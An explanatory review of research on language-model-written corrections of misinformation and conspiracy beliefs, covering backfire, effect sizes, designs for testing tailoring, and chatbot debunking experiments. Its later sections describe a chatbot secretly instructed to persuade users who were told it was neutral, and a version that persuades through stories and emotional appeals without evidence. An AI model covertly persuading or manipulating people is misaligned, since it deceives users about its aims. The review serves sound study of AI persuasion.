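# Tailoring misinformation corrections to individual people with language models: what the evidence shows

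## Why false beliefs are hard to correct, and what language models changed

A correction, also called debunking, is a message or conversation that tells someone a belief is false and explains why. Newspapers, health agencies and fact-checking organisations have published corrections for decades, nearly always in one version for everybody. More recently, researchers have tested corrections written for a single reader by a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model may use the reasons that person gave for the belief, or facts about the person such as party or personality. Whether tailoring improves corrections depends partly on why ordinary ones fall short, which psychologists were studying long before chatbots arrived.

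*The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) defines misinformation broadly, as any information that turns out to be false, and reserves "disinformation" for falsehoods spread in order to deceive or do harm. Conspiracy theories are a narrower category. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) defines them as explanations that attribute important events to secret, malevolent plots by powerful actors. Some conspiracies are real, so experiments on correction concentrate on theories that the evidence clearly contradicts.

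Prebunking aims to protect people before they encounter misinformation. Its best-known form, inoculation, warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them how a trick works, such as plotting only the unusually warm and cold years that make the planet seem to be cooling. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analysed 33 such experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos made people better at telling credible content from manipulative content. This is useful against falsehoods people have yet to encounter, but someone who has believed a specific claim for ten years needs an answer to that claim.

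### What a correction is up against

People can read a correction, accept it, remember it, and still reason from the false claim, which researchers call the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, participants read a report of a fire that mentions arson as the likely cause, and a later message withdraws that claim. When the researchers then ask what the authorities should do next, many participants still reason as though someone set the fire deliberately. This contradicts the simplest theory of false belief, the information deficit model, which holds that people lack the facts and that supplying them should correct the belief.

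Ecker and colleagues describe two explanations, both based on the idea that old information stays in memory and competes with new information. In the first, the reader never properly connects the correction with the falsehood, so thinking of one fails to bring up the other. In the second, the reader has stored both, but the falsehood is easier to recall because a familiar claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering that a later report withdrew it takes effort. Under either explanation, a correction should say what did cause the fire, because "it was not arson" alone leaves a gap in the story that the old cause can fill again. This is why detailed refutations work better than plain retractions. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier ones), likewise reports a consistent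 advantage for refutation texts over other texts in controlled experiments.

Memory is only part of the problem, because people also have preferences about what is true. Ziva Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the classic statement of this idea, argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion tend to search for, build and weigh evidence in ways likely to lead to it, while people who want to be accurate use the methods that seem most appropriate. Popular accounts often omit Kunda's point that people can believe what they want only to the extent that they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. If that is right, a correction that refutes someone's actual justifications should have some effect even on a belief they want to keep.

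For some years, many people thought that correcting a false belief would strengthen it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that corrections could increase belief in the claim they target, and named this the backfire effect. They ran five experiments in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Students read a mock news article in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a passage debunking it. In two experiments, the passage strengthened the belief among those already inclined to hold it. For example, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, describes how journalists and other researchers exaggerated this into a claim that corrections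 generally do harm, which the experiments never supported.

The backfire finding has not held up well. When the Iraq experiment was repeated in 2006, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate, as Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) note in *Processing political misinformation*. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives cared less about the war by then. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested more than 10,100 participants on 52 polarised issues, where backfire would be expected, and found none.

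*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) gives a possible reason why backfire appeared in some studies but not others. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, people rated 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart, and half of the participants saw corrections. No claim backfired more among those who saw corrections than among those who did not. Ratings did rise for some claims, but mostly those on which people gave unstable answers anyway, and the reliability of the measure was negatively correlated with apparent backfire (−.61 and −.73). How strongly people believed a claim, or how much it mattered to them, did not predict backfire. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, not committed conspiracy theorists, though most studies that had reported backfire used similar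 samples. Backfire may still happen in some cases, but that possibility is a poor reason to withhold a correction.

### Reading the numbers

Many of the experiments on conspiracy beliefs ask people to rate a claim before and after the correction on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 for uncertain. The claim, called the focal belief, is usually one that the participant named. Someone who drops 15 points, from 80 to 65, still thinks the claim is more likely true than false. Ratings also drift on their own, and those near the top have more room to fall than to rise, so researchers need a comparison group that gets no correction.

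In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, conspiracy believers discussed their theory with an AI model, and their average belief rating fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. Among those who chatted with the model about something unrelated, such as firefighters or cats and dogs, the average fell 1.4 points. The effect of the correction is the difference, 13.2 points. Cohen's d expresses that difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings spread around the average. The standard deviation before the conversation was about 15 points, so d = 13.2 / 15 = 0.88. By convention, 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

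A different sample of believers would have given a slightly different estimate. The 95% confidence interval, here 0.69 to 1.07 (roughly 10 to 16 points), shows how different. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

The size of d depends on which standard deviation is used as the denominator. This matters in studies of believers, which admit only people who start in the upper half of the scale and so have a narrower spread of ratings at the start. In a companion experiment by the same team, belief fell by 10.9 points, and the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Dividing the change by the average of the two gives d = 0.54, while dividing by the first alone gives 0.70. Comparing changes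 in points is safer where studies share a scale, and a d from a believers-only sample is not directly comparable to one from the general public.

### How much ordinary corrections achieve

Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 studies of corrections and found a moderate average effect, a correlation of r = .35, which converts to a d of about 0.75 for two groups of equal size. That average overstates how well corrections work on real-world falsehoods (r = .14, or a d just under 0.3), because it also includes falsehoods that researchers invented for the experiment and participants had only just heard (r = .48). Corrections were less effective against misinformation about politics (r = .15) than about health (r = .27).

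For a while, corrections seemed to work even less well for scientific misinformation. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis concluded that attempts to debunk it did not, on average, succeed; the later corrected figure was d = 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this null result to how the meta-analysis averaged its data. Some of the underlying experiments measured how much a correction lowered belief, while others measured how much of the falsehood's influence remained afterwards. Chan and Albarracín gave the second kind a minus sign and pooled it with the first, so a correction that removed half of a falsehood's influence would score about zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the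 five they still wanted to lose, and concluding that the diet had no effect.

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the pooled figure as a comparison of correction against falsehood, in which zero means that neither outweighs the other. The relevant number for whether corrections lower belief is the effect of correction alone, which they report as d = 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. This estimate may be somewhat too high because, as they point out, the pattern of published results suggests that researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections failed. Simmons would go further and distrust any average of experiments that differ this much. As a rough guide, an ordinary correction has a small to medium effect on belief.

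Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove a falsehood's influence, though the average remaining effect was tiny (r = −.05) and only just statistically significant. They also found that corrections worked less well when people had met the falsehood repeatedly, when it came from a credible source, or when time had passed before the correction arrived. All three conditions are common outside the laboratory.

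*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested a kind of correction people see on social media, a brief comment from another user. The 3,000 participants, 1,000 each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw only the posts. A second also saw short debunking comments under four of the false posts, and a third saw the same comments with a link to a news organisation's fact check. Participants rated the posts' accuracy from 0 to 3.

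| Country | Change in belief, comment only | Change in belief, comment with link |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 |

Only the last figure for India was statistically significant. Converted to a 0–100 scale, it would be about 5 points, and the smallest British figure would be about a third of a point. British participants already hardly believed the posts, which left little to correct. The comments were also very short, and participants could not click the links, so the experiment tests only brief rebuttals and does not show how longer ones might perform.

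Corrections often fail to reach the people who hold a false belief, or their effects fade. Nyhan argues that these failures explain why false beliefs survive far better than backfire does. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose at once, but it had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. Politicians and sympathetic media had kept repeating the myth after the single correction. Fact checks also reach few of the people who read the false claims. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read an article from an untrustworthy website, and could have read a fact check of that article, did so.

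### One fact-checker and many believers

Tailoring corrections to each person also takes a lot of work. A fact-checker writes one article for everyone who holds a belief, and has to guess why they hold it. Two people may both think that NASA faked the moon landings, one because the flag stood out straight with no wind and the other because they think governments lie about everything. Explaining that a rod held the flag out answers the first person but not the second. A fact-checker could ask each believer for their reasons, but there are a great many believers. Asking wouldn't be enough anyway, because believers bring up metallurgy, ballistics and vaccine trials, and Costello and colleagues observe that any one human expert knows only a small fraction of the relevant counterevidence.

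A language model removes much of this constraint. It is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, so it can cover many subjects, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Each prediction is based on the whole conversation so far, so the reply can address the specific point a person raises, such as the flag.

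Whoever runs a chatbot steers it with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. The same model can be instructed to act as a customer-service assistant or to persuade someone, politely and with evidence, that the theory they have just described is wrong. Researchers can add the person's own words, age, political party or personality scores to the prompt. The model then writes the rebuttal automatically, so each additional one takes some computing time but no additional writer.

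Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations of this kind reduce conspiracy beliefs, and they used this arrangement again in 2026. Participants described a theory they found convincing and the evidence for it, and the model wrote its answers live instead of drawing on prepared messages. In the standard version of the first 2026 experiment, the model wrote an average of 1,226 words per conversation, the length of a fair-sized article, which no fact-checking desk could write for every reader.

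The same process of prediction can also produce fluent, confident errors, though, and people can use a system prompt to request a falsehood as easily as a rebuttal. Making corrections easier to write also does little to help them reach people. The participants had signed up for an online study that included the conversation. Readers of untrustworthy websites don't open the fact checks that already exist, and they have no particular reason to open a chat window either.

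## What "personalised" can mean, and which comparison tests it

"Personalised" has no settled meaning in this research. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* lists definitions that range from adding the reader's name, or saying the message was made especially for them, to changing the information itself. Two experiments on personalised corrections may therefore test different things. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalised AI persuasion as conflicting, since one study found that messages tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, and another found only small effects. The findings may conflict partly because researchers tested different kinds of tailoring against different alternatives.

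### One believer, five kinds of tailoring

Maureen, an invented example, is a 61-year-old retired bookkeeper who thinks NASA faked the moon landings. She rates her belief in the claim at 80 out of 100, and her reason is that the flag stands out straight where there is no wind. She votes Republican and goes to church. Her answers to a personality questionnaire suggest that she is careful and orderly, and online she mostly complains that Washington can't run anything. A generic correction would give her the standard answers to the best-known hoax arguments. A language model could write a different correction, depending on which of these details it is given.

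| Kind of tailoring | What the model receives | What Maureen might read |
|---|---|---|
| Answering stated reasons | Her point about the flag | A horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out |
| Framing to values or group | Her party and religion | The generic correction's facts, told as a story of American skill and courage |
| Adjusting to personality or reasoning style | Her questionnaire scores | The same facts in a numbered list, with a way to check each one |
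| Using posting history | Her recent posts | A government that can't run anything would have had to keep thousands of people quiet for over 50 years |
| Adapting turn by turn | Each reply as she types it | When she objects that the flag also ripples, an explanation of how cloth moves with no air to slow it |

The answer about the rod gives Maureen a fact she may not have seen, while the patriotic version and the numbered list present the generic correction's facts differently. Posting history is a source of information about her. A model could use it to guess her reasons, politics or temperament, so researchers studying posting history need to specify which. Adapting turn by turn nearly always includes answering her stated reasons, because her replies contain new ones.

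Tailoring also varies in how individual it is. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* distinguishes targeting, which aims at a subgroup with a shared characteristic, from tailoring, which aims at a specific person. By that standard the patriotic version is closer to targeting, because any churchgoing Republican would get it, even one who dislikes patriotic appeals.

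Experimenters can separate two kinds of tailoring with a factorial design, in which some people receive one kind, some the other, some both and some neither. The trial behind *An economic evaluation of an online computer-tailored smoking cessation intervention* did this with the content and the wording of advice to smokers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) used the same design to test an AI adviser on investment decisions, with 60 people in each of the four groups. One kind of tailoring matched the adviser's manner to the participant's personality, and the other matched the framing of its arguments to the participant's demographic profile and values. This design can show what each kind does alone and whether the two work better together. An experiment that gave Maureen all five kinds at once could not show which of them had helped.

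### Defining the gain from tailoring

Whether a tailored correction works and whether the tailoring is what makes it work are separate questions. To answer the question about tailoring, researchers need the gain from tailoring, where the same model writes both corrections and gives them the same length, facts and format:

gain from tailoring = average fall in belief after the tailored correction − average fall in belief after the generic correction

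Suppose belief falls by 12 points among people who receive a tailored correction, 10 points among those who receive a generic one, and 1 point among those who chat about cats and dogs. The effect of the tailored correction is 12 − 1 = 11 points, and the gain from tailoring is 12 − 10 = 2 points. A researcher who ran only the tailored and cats-and-dogs groups could not measure the gain from tailoring.

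Each condition in the definition rules out another explanation for a tailored correction's success. A longer message has room for more evidence, a conversation may hold attention better than a page of text, and a newer model may write better. The facts can't always be kept the same. The patriotic and generic versions can contain identical facts, so any difference in their effects comes from the framing. But an answer to Maureen's point about the flag is tailored by choosing the fact about the rod, so it can't be limited to the generic correction's facts. It should instead be compared with a generic correction that has just as many facts, equally accurate and specific, chosen for moon-landing sceptics in general. If the tailored version still does better, the model has picked more useful facts for her.

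People may also respond to a message because they think someone wrote it for them. Experimenters can control for this by introducing both versions in the same words.

### What the usual comparisons can show

The simplest comparison is a control conversation about an unrelated topic, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand used in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). It accounts for drift in the ratings and rules out the novelty of chatting with an AI as an explanation. The remaining difference measures the effect of the whole correction, including its evidence, fluent writing and tailoring. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues changed or removed other features of the conversation one at a time, but every version still addressed the participant's own theory. They left varying the personalisation to future work.

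A static fact sheet is closer to what a health agency would publish, so comparing it with a tailored conversation helps answer the practical question of whether the chatbot is worth having. But this comparison is a poor test of tailoring, because the conversation also differs in length, format and often authorship. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), on pro-environmental behaviour, avoids this problem by including a personalised chat, a chat that uses no personal information, and a static control. The difference between the two chats reflects the personal information, and the difference between the impersonal chat and the static control reflects the chat format.

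To measure the gain from tailoring, a personalised message or conversation should be compared with a generic one from the same model. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) comes close to this. Participants held short debates with a live opponent, either an AI or another person, and only some opponents received anonymised information about the participant. Participants argued for randomly assigned positions, so the experiment tests persuasion in general rather than beliefs they already held. A walking-app trial, reported in *Personalized Mobile App–Based Messaging and Step Tracking for Improving Walking Behavior*, controls other differences more tightly. Both groups had the same rewards, weekly goal of 25,000 steps and step-count comparisons with other users, but the control group got standard health information instead of personalised messages.

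The result can depend on what the tailored message is compared with. Latimer, Brawley and Bassett (2010), in *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, examined 12 studies of exercise advice tailored to how ready people were to start exercising. In six, the control group received no message or one about something else, and the tailored advice did significantly better in all six. In the other six, the control group received generic exercise advice, and the tailored advice did significantly better in one. It did better in three more, but not significantly, so some of these studies may have been too small to detect a real difference.

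Latimer and colleagues also point out that much of the generic advice suited people who were already active, as about 40% of participants were in most of these studies. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, make the general point that writers usually aim a generic message at the average person, so it already fits much of its audience. Maureen's argument about the flag is one of the best known, so any competent generic correction would cover it. Tailoring could help more when someone's reason is unusual.

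### Why mismatched messages exaggerate the gain

Many experiments compare a message tailored to the reader with one tailored to somebody unlike them, so the two differ only in whether they fit. But a message that doesn't fit may do worse than a generic one, and the gap between the two would then include harm done by the mismatch.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared personalised, generic and mismatched messages in two experiments, with 658 and 642 American participants. The messages were appeals for cancer research charities, written as social media posts of up to 280 characters. Each participant saw six posts, three by human writers and three by the language model GPT-4.5, and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Personalised posts addressed the participant's group, one of 24 defined by age, gender, politics and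 religiosity. Mismatched posts addressed the opposite group, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, personalised posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised the least. Among people who gave anything, the share of the money that went to personalised posts was 3.8 percentage points larger than the share that went to falsely personalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.3). If the researchers had compared personalised posts only with falsely personalised ones, they would have reported a benefit from personalisation that the comparison with generic posts did not confirm.

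Personalised posts did raise significantly more than generic ones in the second experiment:

| Outcome, second experiment | Personalised | Generic | Falsely personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus donated per post (all posts) | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Reaction, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), model-written posts | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Rated persuasiveness, 1 to 7, model-written posts | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

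Personalised posts were rated 0.38 points more persuasive than falsely personalised posts but no more persuasive than generic ones, so comparing them only with the falsely personalised posts would be misleading. For donations, the choice of comparison made almost no difference, because falsely personalised and generic posts raised about the same amount. False personalisation therefore doesn't always make a post less effective, but researchers can't tell whether it has unless they also test a generic message.

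The gain in donations was also tiny, about a quarter of a cent per post, and is hard to attribute to the model. GPT-4.5's posts were the same as in the first experiment, but the human writers had changed and now wrote for people like themselves. Caffier and colleagues think this closer fit probably explains the better result.

The harm from mismatching can be much larger when politics is involved. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) showed 1,101 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral advertisement for a fictional crime-reduction organisation. Among moderate liberals, model-estimated attitudes were 1.05 standard deviations lower after the conservative advertisement than after the neutral one, and only 0.07 higher after the liberal one. The benefit of matching was therefore about 6% of the 1.12 standard deviation difference in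 attitudes between the matched and mismatched advertisements. The researchers designed the liberal and conservative advertisements to clash with the other side's politics, so milder mismatches should do less harm.

The 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues covers 702 experiments that matched messages to people's motives, such as their goals and values. It reports an average advantage of r = .20 (d of about 0.4) for matched messages. The advantage was largest when the comparison message conflicted with the reader's motives, so some of that average reflects bad comparison messages. The advantage over a decent generic correction is therefore likely to be smaller.

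### Giving one believer another's rebuttal

In a yoked design, the comparison message is one that was tailored to another participant. Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, with 62 medical students who played a game set in an emergency department. They paired students with similar experience. One student in each pair got help that the game adjusted to their own performance, and the partner got the same help, whether or not they needed it. Since both received the same amount of help, any difference would have to come from the adjustment.

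Applied to corrections, the design would give Maureen's rebuttal to Paul, another invented moon-landing sceptic, who doubts the landings because the shadows in the photographs point in different directions. Both would read the same words, so length, tone, accuracy and number of facts would match. The experimenter would have to remove phrases such as "you mentioned the flag", or Paul would notice that the message was answering someone else. Conversations are harder to yoke because Paul's replies would steer them, so he could at most read Maureen's transcript.

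The main weakness of this design is that borrowed material may fit by accident. In the medical game it fit in 64.9% of scenarios, and Faber and colleagues found no difference between the groups. If accidental fit helps as much as deliberate fit, the design can detect only 35.1% of the true benefit, so a real advantage of 4 points would appear as 1.4. Believers in the same theory often repeat the same few arguments, so accidental fit is a serious risk when testing corrections.

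Pairing people who gave different reasons would reduce the overlap, but it brings back the problem of mismatched messages. A rebuttal that deals only with the flag is worse for Paul than a generic correction that also covers shadows, so a yoked comparison could overstate the gain too. It is safest to run all three groups. Comparing the tailored and yoked groups would show how much it matters whose reasons the message answers, and comparing the tailored and generic groups would show whether tailoring beats what a fact-checker could publish for everyone.

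### How many participants a small gain requires

In a fair comparison, the difference between groups is usually small because both receive a competent correction. An experiment's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. In their second 2026 experiment, Costello and colleagues compared 364 people who received a single tailored message with 336 who had a full conversation. The experiment had 80% power to detect a difference of about 4.6 points. Both versions were tailored, so it tested the effect of conversation, but the same power calculation applies to any two corrections measured in the same way.

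The number of people required rises with the square of the precision. To detect a difference half as large, an experiment needs four times as many participants. Starting from about 350 people per group and 4.6 points, a gain of 2 points requires

350 × (4.6 / 2)² ≈ 1,850 people per group,

or 3,700 for a tailored and a generic group together. Recruitment would have to go well beyond that. Of the 2,082 people who entered that experiment, 903 reached the final analysis, after the team excluded those who used a phone, named no conspiracy theory or did not believe the one they named, among others. At that rate, 3,700 usable participants means recruiting about 8,500.

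With 350 people per group, a true gain of 2 points would reach significance only about 23% of the time, so a null result is weak evidence that tailoring adds nothing. An estimate has to be at least 3.2 points to be significant at this sample size, which means any significant estimate of a true 2-point gain would overstate it by more than half.

Caffier and colleagues needed fewer participants because they showed each one every kind of post. That is difficult with corrections, because someone who has changed their mind about the moon landings after reading one version can't return to their original belief before reading the other.

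A gain of 2 points would be about 15% of the 13.2-point effect that Costello and colleagues found for the full conversation. That seems worth having if the model only needs to read what Maureen has already typed, but less obviously so if someone must first collect her personality scores or posts.

### Choosing an outcome

The most direct measure of a correction is how much people believe the claim afterwards, but a drop in belief is good only if the claim is false. A correction that made someone doubt everything would lower their belief in the moon-landing hoax, but also their trust in true statements about NASA. Accuracy measures account for this by including true statements and counting movement towards the truth. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) scores beliefs this way, with negative numbers meaning greater accuracy. The average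 shift was −0.35 among people who received personalised replies from a chatbot and −0.1 in the control group. This is evidence that the chatbot helped, but the study had no generic chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much tailoring added.

Sharing matters because it spreads a claim to other people, and people can share claims they don't believe. Maureen might stop believing in the hoax and still forward a funny video about it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* criticises earlier persuasion experiments for measuring changes in belief but not behaviour. Results for the two can differ, as they did in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment in which 407 people took advice from an AI assistant in a fictional scenario. The researchers varied the assistant's warmth and whether it framed its advice around the user's interests and background. The cues that affected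 persuasion had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the assistant. The researchers recommend that persuasion experiments measure decisions and include an untailored assistant.

Asking people how persuasive they found a message is easy, which is probably why it is popular, but it is a weak substitute for measuring belief or behaviour. In the donation experiments, rated persuasiveness correlated only moderately with the money people gave (.34 and .38). In the second experiment, people gave personalised and generic model-written posts almost the same rating, even though personalised posts overall raised more money.

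An even cheaper method is to ask a language model to pose as the reader. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), for instance, uses the preferences of simulated readers to select personalised fact-check explanations. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, personalising the chat moved simulated participants in the same direction as real people, but consistently exaggerated the change. Simulated readers may help a researcher choose which drafts to test, but they are unreliable for measuring a difference as small as 2 points.

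## Answering the reasons a person gives

Many experiments on AI-written corrections follow a procedure that Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They suspected that standard rebuttals fail because committed believers often have a lot of detailed information about their theory, much of it wrong, and each relies on different evidence. So they collected each person's evidence first and had a language model answer it.

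Maureen, the moon-landing sceptic, would go through six steps:

1. She describes a conspiracy theory she finds convincing. On the next page she explains what led her to it, which in her case is the flag.
2. A model condenses her answers into one sentence, such as "NASA staged the moon landings on Earth". The researchers instruct it to pass no judgement and to write something she would agree with. A model also checks that her answers really express belief in a conspiracy.
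3. She rates that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers analyse only people who give it at least 50.
4. The model receives the sentence, her rating and an instruction to persuade her out of the belief. Her own explanation goes in as the first message of the conversation, so the model's opening reply can deal with the flag.
5. She answers, and the exchange runs for three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average in 2024.
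6. She rates the same sentence again.

The model writes the sentence that Maureen rates, so a fall in her rating could be misleading. If the sentence read "NASA faked the moon landings, as the stiff flag shows", she might lower her rating because she no longer found the flag convincing, while still believing the landings were faked. Costello and colleagues tested this in their 2026 experiments by telling the model to leave the participant's evidence out of the sentence. Belief fell by 13.3 points with that wording and by 10.9 with the usual one, so people were giving up more than a piece of evidence. The researchers also checked whether explaining a belief at length distorts the first rating. When people gave that rating before explaining, belief fell by 10.3 points, about as much as usual.

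### The first results

The 2024 experiments included 2,190 conspiracy believers. In the first, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo than among people who discussed an unrelated topic (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, which used slightly different questions, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7).

News reports and later papers often summarise this as a 20% reduction. That figure is a proportion of the starting rating (a person at 80 would drop to about 64), not the share of believers who gave up the theory. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who had the debunking conversation ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

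When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, belief in the focal theory had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points. The effects of corrections often fade within weeks, so this durability was almost as surprising as the size of the effect.

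Participants in the first experiment also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories they had not discussed fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, the conversation made people more willing to unfollow accounts that promote the theory they had discussed and to ignore or argue with those who believe it. It did not significantly reduce their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory, but few had wanted to do so beforehand.

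The evidence for spillover to other beliefs is weaker than the evidence for the main result. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people who had discussed theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk were no less inclined than others to suspect a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting. Their belief in other popular theories fell by 3.3 points, but the estimate shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who returned for the follow-up.

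A correction should also leave true beliefs alone. In the 2024 study, 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MKUltra experiments. Their belief did not fall, and the effect differed significantly from that on other participants, but the group was so small that the estimate for it ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. A professional fact-checker also examined 128 claims the model made in sample conversations on 11 common topics, and rated 127 true and one misleading.

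### Removing one ingredient at a time

A conversation like Maureen's combines evidence with politeness, long fluent answers and a partner that the researchers describe as neutral. Any of these might explain its effect. The first 2026 experiment by Costello and colleagues was a set of ablations, which change or remove one feature of a treatment to see whether the effect shrinks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,290 believers to the standard conversation with GPT-4 or to one of seven variations.

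| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just the Facts | The model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | The model keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Adversarial | Participants expect a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Overt | Participants know that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
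| No Facts | The model persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence omits the participant's evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rate the belief before elaborating | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |

Only the No Facts version did detectably worse than the standard one. The researchers told the model to clearly present the theory as false, but not to use counterevidence, critical thinking or alternative explanations. The model used stories and appeals to feelings instead. It compared the world to a bustling marketplace when talking to someone who believed that the Illuminati control the world, and that person's belief rating fell from 85 to 65. It asked someone who thought the US government had organised the 9/11 attacks to think of the bereaved families, and that person's rating stayed at 60.

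The effect of persuasion without reasons may be even smaller than 3.8 points. The first experiment had no control conversation, and in the second, ratings fell by 1.4 points among people who had only chatted about something else. The model also sometimes broke its instructions. For example, one message invited a participant to imagine a worldwide group keeping a secret for centuries, which is a good reason to doubt a conspiracy.

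The No Facts conversations averaged less than one specific factual claim each, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Their length does not explain why they failed. They averaged 829 words, while the concise version averaged 588 and worked at least as well as the standard one.

The other versions showed no clear difference in effect from the standard one, but the comparisons were imprecise. Each could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that each of these versions kept at least half of the effect, but the comparisons would probably have missed a loss of a fifth.

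That uncertainty matters most for the Overt version, since a public agency could hardly run a debunking service that hid its purpose. In the standard version, participants read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", while the AI had hidden instructions to persuade them. In the Overt version, they read beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was false. Belief still fell by 9.1 points. Telling people made the fall an estimated 1.8 points smaller, with an interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. The correction clearly still worked when people knew its purpose, though knowing may have weakened it.

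Participants in the Overt version and those who expected a debate still read the sentence about neutrality. The experiment shows that people can learn the AI's goal in advance and still change their minds. It is a weaker test of whether the AI has to seem impartial, because the researchers never removed the statement that it was.

### What the model wrote and what people noticed

To find out what separated successful conversations from unsuccessful ones, Costello and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the opening reply in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which they then combined into five groups. This analysis covered the standard, Just the Facts, Concise and No Facts versions. For each standard deviation more of a strategy, belief fell further by:

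| Strategy group | Extra fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 4.9 |
| Sources and experts | 3.2 |
| Rapport and common ground | −0.1 |
| Harms and empathy | −0.8 |
| Stories, metaphors and examples | −1.1 |

The last three figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. These are correlations, and strong evidence may be easier to produce against a weak theory, which would make evidence look more effective than it is. But the random assignment supports the result for rapport. In the Just the Facts version, the model built 1.4 standard deviations less rapport than usual, and belief fell just as much.

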